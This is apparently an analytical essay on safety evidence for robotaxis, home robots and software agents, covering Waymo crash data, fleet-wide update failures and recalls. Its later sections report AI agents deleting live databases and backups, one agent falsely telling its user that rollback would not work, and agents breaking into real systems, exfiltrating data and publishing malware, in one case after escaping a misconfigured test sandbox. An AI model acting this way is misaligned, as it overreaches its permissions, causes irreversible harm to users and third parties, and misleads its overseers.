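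Even a perfectly measured injury rate needs a baseline. For driving, researchers have police reports, mileage estimates and decades of practice, and the comparison is still easy to get wrong. In an example from Waymo, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. Self-driving companies count every crash that involves one of their cars, so comparing their rate with total crashes per mile for human drivers makes them look about twice as bad as they are. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

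Driving injuries can be counted per mile, but housework has no accepted unit like that. A company could count injuries per hour, task or household. If its robot works 4 hours a day, also counting the 20 hours it stands idle would make the hourly injury rate six times lower. There is also no agreed figure for how often people hurt themselves or others while cooking and cleaning. Even equal injury rates would not settle whether the robot is acceptable, because the people at risk would be different. Someone chopping vegetables mostly risks their own fingers, but if a robot does it, any injury is to a bystander.

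### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence about physical AI systems comes from robotaxis, which have driven many miles and can be compared with human drivers. Waymo (2026) reported on September 24 that, by the end of June, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance. It takes the human rates from police reports and mileage data for the same areas, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injuries in general, it also adds an estimate of crashes not reported to the police. The crash counts and intervals below are calculated from Waymo's published rates. The intervals are exact 95% intervals for small counts, the same kind Waymo uses, and don't include uncertainty in the human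 rates.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. These differences are too large to be due to chance. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it is based on only three crashes, but even its lower end is a large improvement.

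The results for single cities show why the intervals matter. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city. In Los Angeles, its cars drove 67 million miles, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.045 such crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, they drove only 8.6 million miles, and the upper bound of 0.35 is above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta record is consistent with a very safe car, but an average human driver could also have achieved it with some luck.

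Deaths are still too rare for a reliable comparison. Waymo's total is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that was the minimum for a fleet that causes no deaths and only has to show that it matches the national death rate. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately, and includes them with serious injuries.

Critics have pointed out other limits. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways and cannot adjust for the time of day. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, as well as old cars with poor brakes, so a car can be safer than that average without being safer than a careful driver in a new car. A study with the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this last point by comparing Waymo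 with human drivers in recent car models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

Two omissions seem more important for robots in general. First, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car. The comparison therefore excludes cases where its car makes two others collide, or where an ambulance gets stuck behind a stalled robotaxi, as happened in the San Francisco power outage. Second, the totals combine every software version that Waymo has used. The company correctly argues that splitting them would leave too few miles for each version. It also argues that recent miles dominate because the fleet has grown so quickly. But the average over several years could still look safe even if one release last month was bad.

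Waymo uses tests and a written safety argument to decide whether a new version is ready, and treats this crash record as a later check. It could hardly use the record earlier, since the data comes from cars already carrying passengers. A maker of home robots that wanted similar evidence would first have to place thousands of machines with families.

### Ways to need fewer hours

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show safety in time, and GlobalSpec lists the alternatives that their report suggested, among them simulators, mathematical models, accelerated tests and pilot studies. Several methods can reduce the hours that a robot needs. Each replaces some of the missing experience with an assumption. (Shadow mode adds nothing to the count, because a robot that does not act cannot hurt anyone.)

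One method is to count near misses or minor harms, which are more common than serious injuries. If one hard contact in 1,000 causes a serious injury, a robot with fewer than one hard contact per 10,000 hours meets the target of one serious injury per 10 million hours. Showing that takes 30,000 hours without a hard contact, which 20 robots can collect in about a year. A severity model refines the ratio by predicting injury from the speed, force and body part involved.

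Estimating serious failures from minor ones requires a known, stable ratio between them, and Waymo's data show that the ratio may change. Among human drivers, about one in 18 injury crashes was serious. At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three, so the estimate would have made the cars look more dangerous than they were. The same method would make a robot look safer than it is if it rarely touches anyone but is usually holding a pan of hot oil when it does.

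Importance sampling concentrates testing on dangerous situations, then weights the results to correct for how rare those situations are, much as off-policy estimation does. Suppose a child grabs the arm of a robot carrying hot soup once in 100,000 hours. Developers simulate the event 10,000 times, and the robot scalds the child in 5 of them. The estimated rate is one scalding per 200 million hours. This method requires no field hours, but it does require a correct figure for how often children grab the arm, a simulator that models spilled soup accurately, and a complete list of dangerous situations. In a related study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Such a study covers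 only crashes that human drivers have already had.

Conservative Bayesian inference uses what engineers believed before the test. Suppose they have good reason to be 90% sure that the robot causes no more than one serious injury per 100 million hours. The method then assumes the least favorable case consistent with that belief, which is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one per 100 million hours and a 10% chance that it is just above the permitted one per 10 million. In that case, 8.3 million hours without a serious injury are enough to be 95% sure that the robot meets the target, instead of 30 million. If the engineers start out only 50% sure, they need 33 million hours, so the method doesn't shorten the test. The reduction depends entirely on the initial 90% belief, so people who don't share it have no reason to accept the result.

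Sequential tests can save developers many trials when comparing two robot policies. Developers check the results after every trial and stop as soon as the difference is clear, following rules that account for repeated checking. Without such rules, a developer who keeps testing until the results look good will find false improvements far more often than 5% of the time. The same problem applies to a company that simply extends its injury test after each injury. Sequential tests assume that conditions stay comparable from one trial to the next, and they work best for common outcomes such as missed grasps.

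When serious injuries are rare, a sequential test can reject a dangerous robot early, but it cannot approve a safe one early. Suppose a test approves any robot that causes no serious injuries in *T* hours. A robot at the limit of one serious injury per 10 million hours would pass with probability e^(−*T*/10,000,000). To keep this probability below 5%, *T* must be at least 30 million hours. No stopping rule can shorten the required time without other evidence.

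A safety case is a structured argument that combines the other kinds of evidence. It breaks the claim "this robot is safe enough" into smaller claims about particular hazards and supports each with tests, calculations or design facts. Some hazards then need very few hours of field operation. If a robot's arm is too weak to crush a hand, nobody has to run it for 30 million hours to show that it won't. Field hours only have to cover the remaining hazards, such as hot liquids and falls. A safety case assumes that the list of hazards is complete and that each supporting claim is true. Cruise's scheme for handling faults, for example, did not cover a pedestrian trapped under a car that was working normally.

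The safety case seems the most promising of these methods for home robots, largely because a robot's weight and motor strength stay the same when its software changes. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because two competent engineers can read the same argument and disagree about whether a hazard is missing.

### The same arithmetic for software agents

The rule of three applies to software agents too. To show that a coding agent deletes the wrong database in fewer than one task in a million, its developers need three million tasks without such a deletion. But they can run those tasks in copies of the same sandbox. If each task takes ten minutes and 10,000 copies run at once, the test finishes in 50 hours. A hundred robots doing ten-minute tasks around the clock would need about seven months, plus the time to tidy up after each task, and a failure during the test could seriously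 injure someone.

Developers of software agents can also rerun the whole test for each new version, so they don't have to argue about whether old trials still count. A robot company that reran its test for injuries with each version would have to wait two years between updates.

As with dry runs, this advantage disappears when a failure depends on how real people respond. Even then, evidence builds up quickly, because a popular agent can have millions of conversations within days.

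## Software updates that affect a whole fleet

A robot's control software is a set of files, so its developers can roll it back much as they would a coding agent's work. But the rollback does not undo anything the robot did while running that software.

Companies usually deliver new software versions as over-the-air updates, which reach machines already in use through a network connection. One update can change the behavior of thousands of robots within days and can give all of them the same fault. When many machines fail from a shared cause, engineers call it a correlated failure.

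### Ten thousand failures in one day

Suppose a company has 10,000 robots, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. On average, one robot fails per day. If the failures are independent, about 37% of days have no failures, and a day with five or more happens only about once every nine months.

Now suppose that every failure has the same cause, such as a date the software can't handle, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each day. On almost all days nothing fails, but about once in 27 years all 10,000 robots fail together. The average is still one failure a day, and each owner faces the same risk as before. But a repair team that can fix 20 robots a day, which could easily keep up with independent failures, would need 500 days to repair the whole fleet after a shared one.

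Most fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. If *N* robots each fail with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between any two robots' failures, the variance of the daily count is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a day's count typically is from the average. In this fleet it is about 1 when ρ is 0, about 10 when ρ is 0.01, and about 100 when ρ is 1, so even a weak correlation makes the worst days much worse.

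A shared fault can also stay hidden for a long time. The company in the example has a 96% chance of going a whole year without a failure. After such a year, it would have only 365 days of evidence about causes that affect every robot at once. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3/365, or a 0.8% chance per day of losing the whole fleet. Counting all 3.65 million robot-days separately would give a bound of about one failure per million robot-days, but that applies only to faults that strike robots independently.

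Many faults shared by a fleet appear only in particular situations. Every car may misjudge school buses, but only a car that meets one will drive past it. The failures therefore happen a few at a time, which gives people a chance to notice the pattern. One car's error is also much stronger evidence about the rest of its fleet than one human driver's violation is about other drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety, drew such an inference in October 2025 after a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Georgia. It judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

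### The school bus recall

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall report with NHTSA. Despite the name, a software recall may not take the vehicles off the road. ABC11's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) first stated that Waymo was pulling its cars off the road, but the station later corrected this.

A software update caused the school bus fault, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. The update, dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

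Waymo's software release reached most of its fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on September 22. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a correction in stages between November 5 and 17. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10, after every car had received the correction. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

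Waymo finished rolling out the correction 56 days after the first known incident. Installing it took only 12 of those days. Waymo spent the other 44 noticing the problem, finding its cause, and writing and testing new code, and a faster network connection would not have shortened any of that work.

It is still unclear whether the correction worked. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, but Waymo declined because it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers.

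At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. A software update to the cars can't correct a remote worker's mistake unless it stops the cars from relying on the worker's answer.

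On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was fully installed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

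The correction could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks, and the period since then could include up to 36 or so school weeks, depending on when NHTSA's count ends. If incidents had fallen from 2 a week to 0.6, there would have been 18 before the correction and about 22 after it. The fleet has also grown. But the correction was supposed to stop the cars from passing school buses, so any large number of later incidents means that Waymo either left part of the fault in place or missed other causes.

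Press reports also disagree about when the incidents in Austin happened. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) places all 19 of the district's recorded violations after the update. That is hard to reconcile with the recall filing, in which Waymo dated all 12 citations it knew of to November 14 or earlier. Claims Journal also reports 19 violations but does not say that they all followed the update, and its account seems more likely to be right.

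### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to restrict its whole fleet from driving when and where fast roads were more likely to flood. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on May 6, and NHTSA told the company to describe that remedy in an amended report.

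Closed freeway lanes have been a more persistent problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) traces it to Phoenix, where six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in April, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about planned closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on June 16, and started returning cars to freeways on June 25. All of its driverless cars had the new software by June 29.

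From October 1 to November 6, eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo changed its software again on November 6 to reduce the problem, but *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later. Another car then tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway driving nationwide.

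On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes and still has no final remedy. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer. Waymo had completed an update for that fault on November 6, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

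| Hazard | Recall filed | Vehicles | State of the remedy when filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | December 10, 2025 | 3,067 | Installed by November 17 |
| Flooded fast roads | May 6, 2026 | 3,791 | Restrictions in force, final remedy in development |
| Freeway construction zones | June 17, 2026 | 3,871 | Rollout begun, complete on June 29 |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 19, 2026 | 4,488 | Freeway driving suspended, remedy in development |
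| Police directing traffic | November 19, 2026 | 4,488 | Installed by November 6 |

The first three vehicle counts come from the filings. The November count comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Rivers understands each recall to cover the entire fleet, and Wilkins's "over 4,400" is consistent with this count. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871, but that is the number in the June recall, so somebody probably confused the June and November figures. The table's counts add up to almost 20,000 vehicles, more than four times the size of the fleet, because most of the cars were counted several times.

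Between April and November, Waymo made three sets of changes to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, and each time more cars drove into them. The causes may differ, since missing a sign on a ramp and driving through a gap between cones are different errors. Still, a company can update every car quickly without solving the problem. The clusters of incidents also look like correlated failures, because cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same confusing roadworks, while human drivers would vary more.

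### Tesla, Jeep and the confused vacuum cleaners

Rollback worked well for Tesla in 2021. On October 23, the company sent a new version of its driver-assistance software to customers testing it. Some of the cars began to warn of collisions and brake when nothing was in the way, which could have caused rear-end collisions. Tesla traced the fault to a communication failure between two computer chips. On October 24, Elon Musk announced a return to the previous version, and a corrected version soon followed. Tesla's recall covered 11,704 cars, and by October 29 all but 17 had the correction. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the fault.

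In October 2025, an update to some Jeep Wrangler plug-in hybrids cut their power while people were driving, in some cases reportedly at highway speed. The update was reportedly for the cars' communications equipment, so owners had little reason to expect it to affect the motor. The cars did not fail right after installation, so a quick check in the driveway would not have revealed the fault. The manufacturer, Stellantis, stopped the rollout and told owners who had already installed the update not to use the hybrid or electric modes until they received a fix.

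Home robots have had faulty updates too. In the best-known case, in early 2021, owners of some Roomba vacuum cleaners complained that, after an update, the robots spun around, bumped into furniture and could not find their charging docks. The maker, iRobot, said a fix would take several weeks to reach everyone. As with the cars, new software had disrupted navigation, but a light vacuum cleaner can do little damage by driving the wrong way.

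There seems to be no well-documented case of an update making a fleet of humanoids or warehouse robots dangerous. That is only weak evidence of safety, because these fleets are small and their makers do not publish detailed defect reports like those carmakers file with NHTSA. Humanoids can share a software flaw. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed that several Unitree models used the same built-in encryption keys, which let an attacker take control of a robot via Bluetooth. An infected robot could then infect others nearby. An attacker can also choose when the robots fail, so even a fault that would rarely occur by chance could affect many of them at once.

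### Limiting how far a fault spreads

The most common defense against a faulty update is gradual release, in which a company installs the update on a small share of its machines and watches them before installing it on the rest. If a company with 10,000 robots starts with 100, a fault that shows up immediately can affect only those 100.

Gradual release works less well for rare faults. Suppose each of the 100 robots works four hours a day, or 2,800 hours a week in total. If the update causes one accident per 1,000 hours, a one-week trial has a 94% chance of revealing the fault. If it causes one per 100,000 hours, the chance is under 3%. The company would probably approve the update, and the full fleet would then have an accident every two or three days.

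The school bus fault was of this rarer kind. Waymo received 12 citations within about seven weeks, while its cars were driving roughly two million miles a week, or one citation per 1.2 million miles. A trial on 1% of the fleet would have covered 20,000 miles a week and led to a citation about every 60 weeks. The cars passed buses more often than they received citations, so careful monitoring could have found the fault sooner, but a small random trial would probably still have missed it during the month or so that the August release took to reach most of the fleet. Testing the release on routes near schools at the start and end of the school day would have found the fault much faster, but somebody would first have had to suspect that school buses might be a problem.

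Companies can also set a release to halt automatically when failures reach a limit. Suppose the 100 trial robots normally drop a total of two objects a day, and the release halts if they drop six or more in one day. If the update triples the rate of drops, this rule has a 55% chance of halting the release on any given day and a 91% chance over three days. If the update is harmless, the rule still has a 5% chance of halting the release over three days. A lower limit would catch bad updates sooner but would also stop more good ones.

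A halt rule works only if something records the failure. The Waymo cars that passed school buses had calculated that moving on was correct, so a rule based on their own assessment would not have detected an error. Waymo discovered the first incident through separate monitoring of its cars in the field. Stopping a release also doesn't fix machines that already have the update. They need another version or a restriction, and may have to reach a safe resting state before installing either.

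Version diversity means running different software on different parts of the fleet, so that one fault cannot affect every machine. It costs more, because developers have to test and maintain each version, and the versions may still share faults. Waymo's flood recall covered both the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system, so running two generations gave no protection against that fault. Diversity could be even harder with foundation models. If five companies sell different robots that all rely on the same model in the cloud, a bad change to that model could affect all five brands at once.

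A company that keeps the previous version on each machine can return to it quickly, as Tesla did. But a rollback removes only the faults that the update introduced. The flood recall covered software going back to March 2022, so Waymo had no recent version without the fault. An older version may also contain security flaws that the update was meant to fix.

Rollback also requires a machine that can still receive instructions. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start properly, and people had to repair them by hand. A robot in the same state might also be holding something heavy or blocking a doorway.

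A large advantage of restricting where machines operate, compared with the other defenses, is that a company can do it before understanding the fault. Waymo could keep its cars off roads at risk of flooding on the day of the incident, before it knew how to make them stop for water. But a restriction only helps if it covers the places where the danger occurs. Better information about planned closures in Phoenix did not prevent cars from driving between cones near San Francisco a month later. Restrictions also lose the company business and deprive customers of a service, which may be one reason Waymo refused to keep its cars away from Austin's schools.

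### The case for updating quickly

These risks have to be weighed against the harm that updates prevent. To fix a mechanical fault, a carmaker has to notify owners and produce new parts, and owners have to take their cars to a dealer. This often takes months, and some owners never go. Tesla's software update reached more than 99% of the affected cars within a week. Waymo owns all of its cars, so it does not have to persuade anyone to accept an update. A restriction or a rollback can take effect within hours. A new correction usually takes longer, and Waymo spent weeks on those for school buses and construction zones, but it can improve every machine in the fleet after only one has made a mistake.

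Wilson reports that Waymo considers existing recall procedures a poor fit for software that companies improve continuously. The objection is reasonable, since Waymo had already corrected two of the five faults in the table when it filed the recalls. The filings are still useful because they commit a company to a public description of the fault and a date by which it was fixed. In its school bus query, NHTSA compares later incidents with such a date.

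How quickly a company should release a correction depends on how much harm the existing fault does in the meantime. Suppose a fault in 10,000 robots injures one person a week, and the company could install a correction either at once or steadily over four weeks. The gradual release would leave half the fleet uncorrected on average, leading to about two more injuries than an immediate release. But if there is also a 1% chance that the correction contains a new fault that would injure 500 people before anyone could stop it, releasing it at once adds an expected five injuries. The gradual release is then safer, as long as its early stages reveal the new fault. If the old fault injured five people a week, the gradual release would lead to about ten more injuries, and the immediate release would be safer.

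A company can often avoid this choice by restricting its robots immediately and releasing the fix gradually. A home robot that has started to spill hot drinks could stop carrying them the same day and keep folding laundry while developers test the new software on a hundred machines. This is harder when nobody knows which task is dangerous, or when somebody depends on the task, such as a disabled owner who needs the robot's help to get out of bed.

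## Software agent errors that cannot be undone

A software agent can also do harm that restoring an earlier version can't reverse. If it reveals a secret, pays the wrong person or publishes faulty code, rolling back its files doesn't affect anyone who has already read the secret, spent the money or installed the code. Critics can therefore object that software errors can be more permanent than the argument implies.

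In the best-known incidents, coding agents deleted companies' live databases, but the companies recovered their data, so these incidents are weak evidence for this objection. Some lesser-known cases support it better.

### Deletion that reaches the backups

A backup protects against deletion only if the same action can't delete the backup too. On April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. When its login details failed in the staging environment, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. This deleted the live database and its backups. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

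Crane published this account more than 30 hours later, when Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and Crane said the newer data was gone. Chandler (2026) writes in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that PocketOS ultimately had to recover from the old backup, but the same article quotes a Railway employee who said the company had restored the data.

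Both companies confirmed that the data was recovered. Crane posted on April 27 that Railway had recovered it, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was running again with all its data. The old backup was a stopgap for about two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

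Railway keeps disaster backups at a separate site in case it loses a data center, and Hoodline (2026) reports that Railway's engineers used these to recover the data. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable to the customer, so it is unclear whether they were destroyed.

PocketOS's data was therefore recoverable, but only with Railway's help, which Railway does not promise to everyone. When a customer called persone950, who had no backup, asked in *Database Recovery* for help with a database deleted by mistake, Railway replied automatically that it doesn't recover data "lost to user-initiated actions".

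In an earlier case, the agent gave misleading information about recovery. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway, Fortune reports. If he had believed the agent and rebuilt the records by hand, he would have incurred a large expense for an error that could be undone.

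Chandler describes a third case, from March 2026, in which Claude Code deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. Amazon's cloud service restored it within 24 hours, after the founder, Alexey Grigorev, upgraded to a plan with faster support.

In each case, a copy survived the agent's mistake. Copies at the same provider are not always enough, even when no AI agent is involved. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund worth $124 billion, despite copies in several regions. Without a backup at another company, the fund would have lost everything it stored there, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). Less than a month after Railway recovered PocketOS's data, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway's service offline.

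### Transfers and decisions outside the system

Even a perfect backup restores only the system it copies. When PocketOS went back to its three-month-old backup, its database no longer included its newest customers, but the payment company Stripe still had them on record and kept billing them. As in the cash machine problem, restoring one system left the other unchanged. The recovered database would have lacked whatever PocketOS's customers entered during the two days on the old backup, so somebody would have had to merge the two versions.

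A payment to the wrong person is harder to fix than a missing record. The sender can correct its own records at once, but it has no authority over the account that now holds the money. A card company can often force a refund, which compensates for the error. Usually no institution can do this for a cryptocurrency payment, so the sender depends on the recipient to return the money.

Rolling back an error also does not undo what people did because of it. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived at rental counters to pick up cars, and the staff had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the rental businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Recovering the database on Monday did not restore the time people had lost, and it would not have helped a traveler who had given up and taken a train.

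People may act on an error without knowing about it. Suppose an agent wrongly records that a job applicant failed a background check, and the employer hires somebody else. Correcting the record takes a few seconds, but the applicant has already lost the job.

### Disclosure

When data leaks, somebody else gets a copy, and the owner can't check whether that person has deleted it. Rolling back the database doesn't help, because the leak left the original data unchanged.

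Some secrets can be made useless after a leak, as when a company changes a password. After a breach at the phone company Optus, which did not involve an AI agent, the Australian government found that 36,900 Medicare numbers had leaked. It planned to issue new cards with slightly altered numbers within about three to four weeks, according to iTnews' *Services Australia now has the Optus data it asked for*. Issuing new cards compensates for the leak but does not undo it, because the old numbers are still known, though less useful to a thief. A patient's medical history cannot be replaced, and someone hiding from a violent former partner may have to move if their address leaks.

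An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal in 2026 did little direct harm, but it took a long time to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. On June 19, OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. While researching medical spending, its assigned task, the agent broke into a statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs.

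OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, 83 days after the breach, on September 10. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data were aggregated statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was slightly more cautious, saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News's *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

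If the files had contained patient records, nobody could have warned the patients for almost three months. The breach also led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and it strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. Deleting OpenAI's copy of the files would not reverse any of that.

Claude Opus 4.7 caused a more serious disclosure during a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the model attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It obtained credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's September reassessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An owner can restore deleted records from a backup only if they know the records are missing. Anthropic initially reached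 two of the three organizations affected by the incidents in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### Code that other people install

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that checks packages for malware, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get into one of its databases.

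Removing a package from the registry stops new downloads but does not remove copies already installed. The owner of each of the 15 systems would have had to find the package, remove it, and replace any credentials it might have exposed. Copies can also spread after the package is removed from the registry. If 15 companies each built a faulty package into a product with 1,000 customers, the package could reach 15,000 more systems without another download from the registry.

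The instructions for the exercise stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic at first considered this closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September, it concluded that the model had been reckless and had disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real.

### When a test environment has a way out

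The errors at PocketOS and Anthropic both began in places where mistakes were supposed to be harmless. They weaken premise 2, that developers can try software in a copy of its environment, because a copy is safe only if the agent can't reach anything outside it. At PocketOS, the agent was working in staging but found an access key that also worked on the live system. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete databases.

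Running many tests also gives such a flaw more chances to cause harm. In July, Anthropic reported that six of the 141,006 exercise runs it had reviewed broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500. The earlier calculation required three million test tasks to show that a coding agent rarely deletes the wrong database. At the same rate, about 128 of those tasks would break into a real system. The true number would probably be far lower, because ordinary coding tasks should be much safer than hacking exercises with the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its first search had missed, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

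### Karpathy's comparison with self-driving

Levine's case for household robots was that many of their tasks are more forgiving than driving. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, argued in October 2025 that serious software is no more forgiving than driving. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he says that a convincing demonstration can come many years before a usable product when failures have serious consequences. Each additional "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same work. Karpathy estimates that Tesla added two or three nines in five years.

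Karpathy puts production software, which customers depend on, in the same category. One mistake can create a security hole that leaks millions of Social Security numbers. A driving error can injure or kill, but Karpathy considers the possible harm from software "almost unbounded". His argument does not cover casual programming, where a failure matters little.

Patel adds that software agents can accumulate experience very quickly. Patel's figure for human drivers is one mistake every 400,000 miles, or every 16,000 hours at an average of 25 mph. Ten thousand copies of an agent can work that many hours in 96 minutes, so if they were as reliable per hour as those drivers, together they would still make about 15 mistakes a day.

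Karpathy is right that some software errors are too harmful to learn from by trial and error. His description of the possible harm as "almost unbounded" is harder to defend, because a data leak usually harms each person much less than a car crash does. But if ten million people each spend two hours replacing documents and checking their bank accounts, they lose 20 million hours in total, or about 2,300 years. People disagree about whether many small losses can add up to something as bad as a death. A company can also prevent such a leak by not giving an agent access to ten million records, whereas a self-driving car has to share the road with pedestrians to be useful.

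### How errors spread

A typical harmful error by a robot differs from one by a software agent in several ways besides how easily people can undo it.

| | Robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About a second to break something, but limited to what the robot can reach | Seconds to delete or send a whole database |
| People reached | Usually one household or work area | Anyone who depends on the system or appears in its data |
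| Copying | A broken cup does not break other cups | Leaked data and published code can multiply at almost no cost |
| Visibility | Usually obvious to anyone in the room | Often invisible, especially when an agent only reads data |
| Delay before discovery | Usually seconds to hours | Minutes for a deletion, sometimes months for a leak |
| Worst bodily harm | Death or permanent injury, usually of people nearby | None directly, but possibly many deaths if the software controls vital services |

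There are exceptions for both robots and software agents. A robot that loosens a pipe behind a dishwasher may cause a leak that nobody sees for weeks, and a shared software fault can make a whole fleet of robots fail together. Some software errors are obvious, and Crane was contacting Railway within ten minutes of the deletion. But when Claude models broke into other companies' systems, the break-ins went unnoticed for much longer. The fourth took place in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August.

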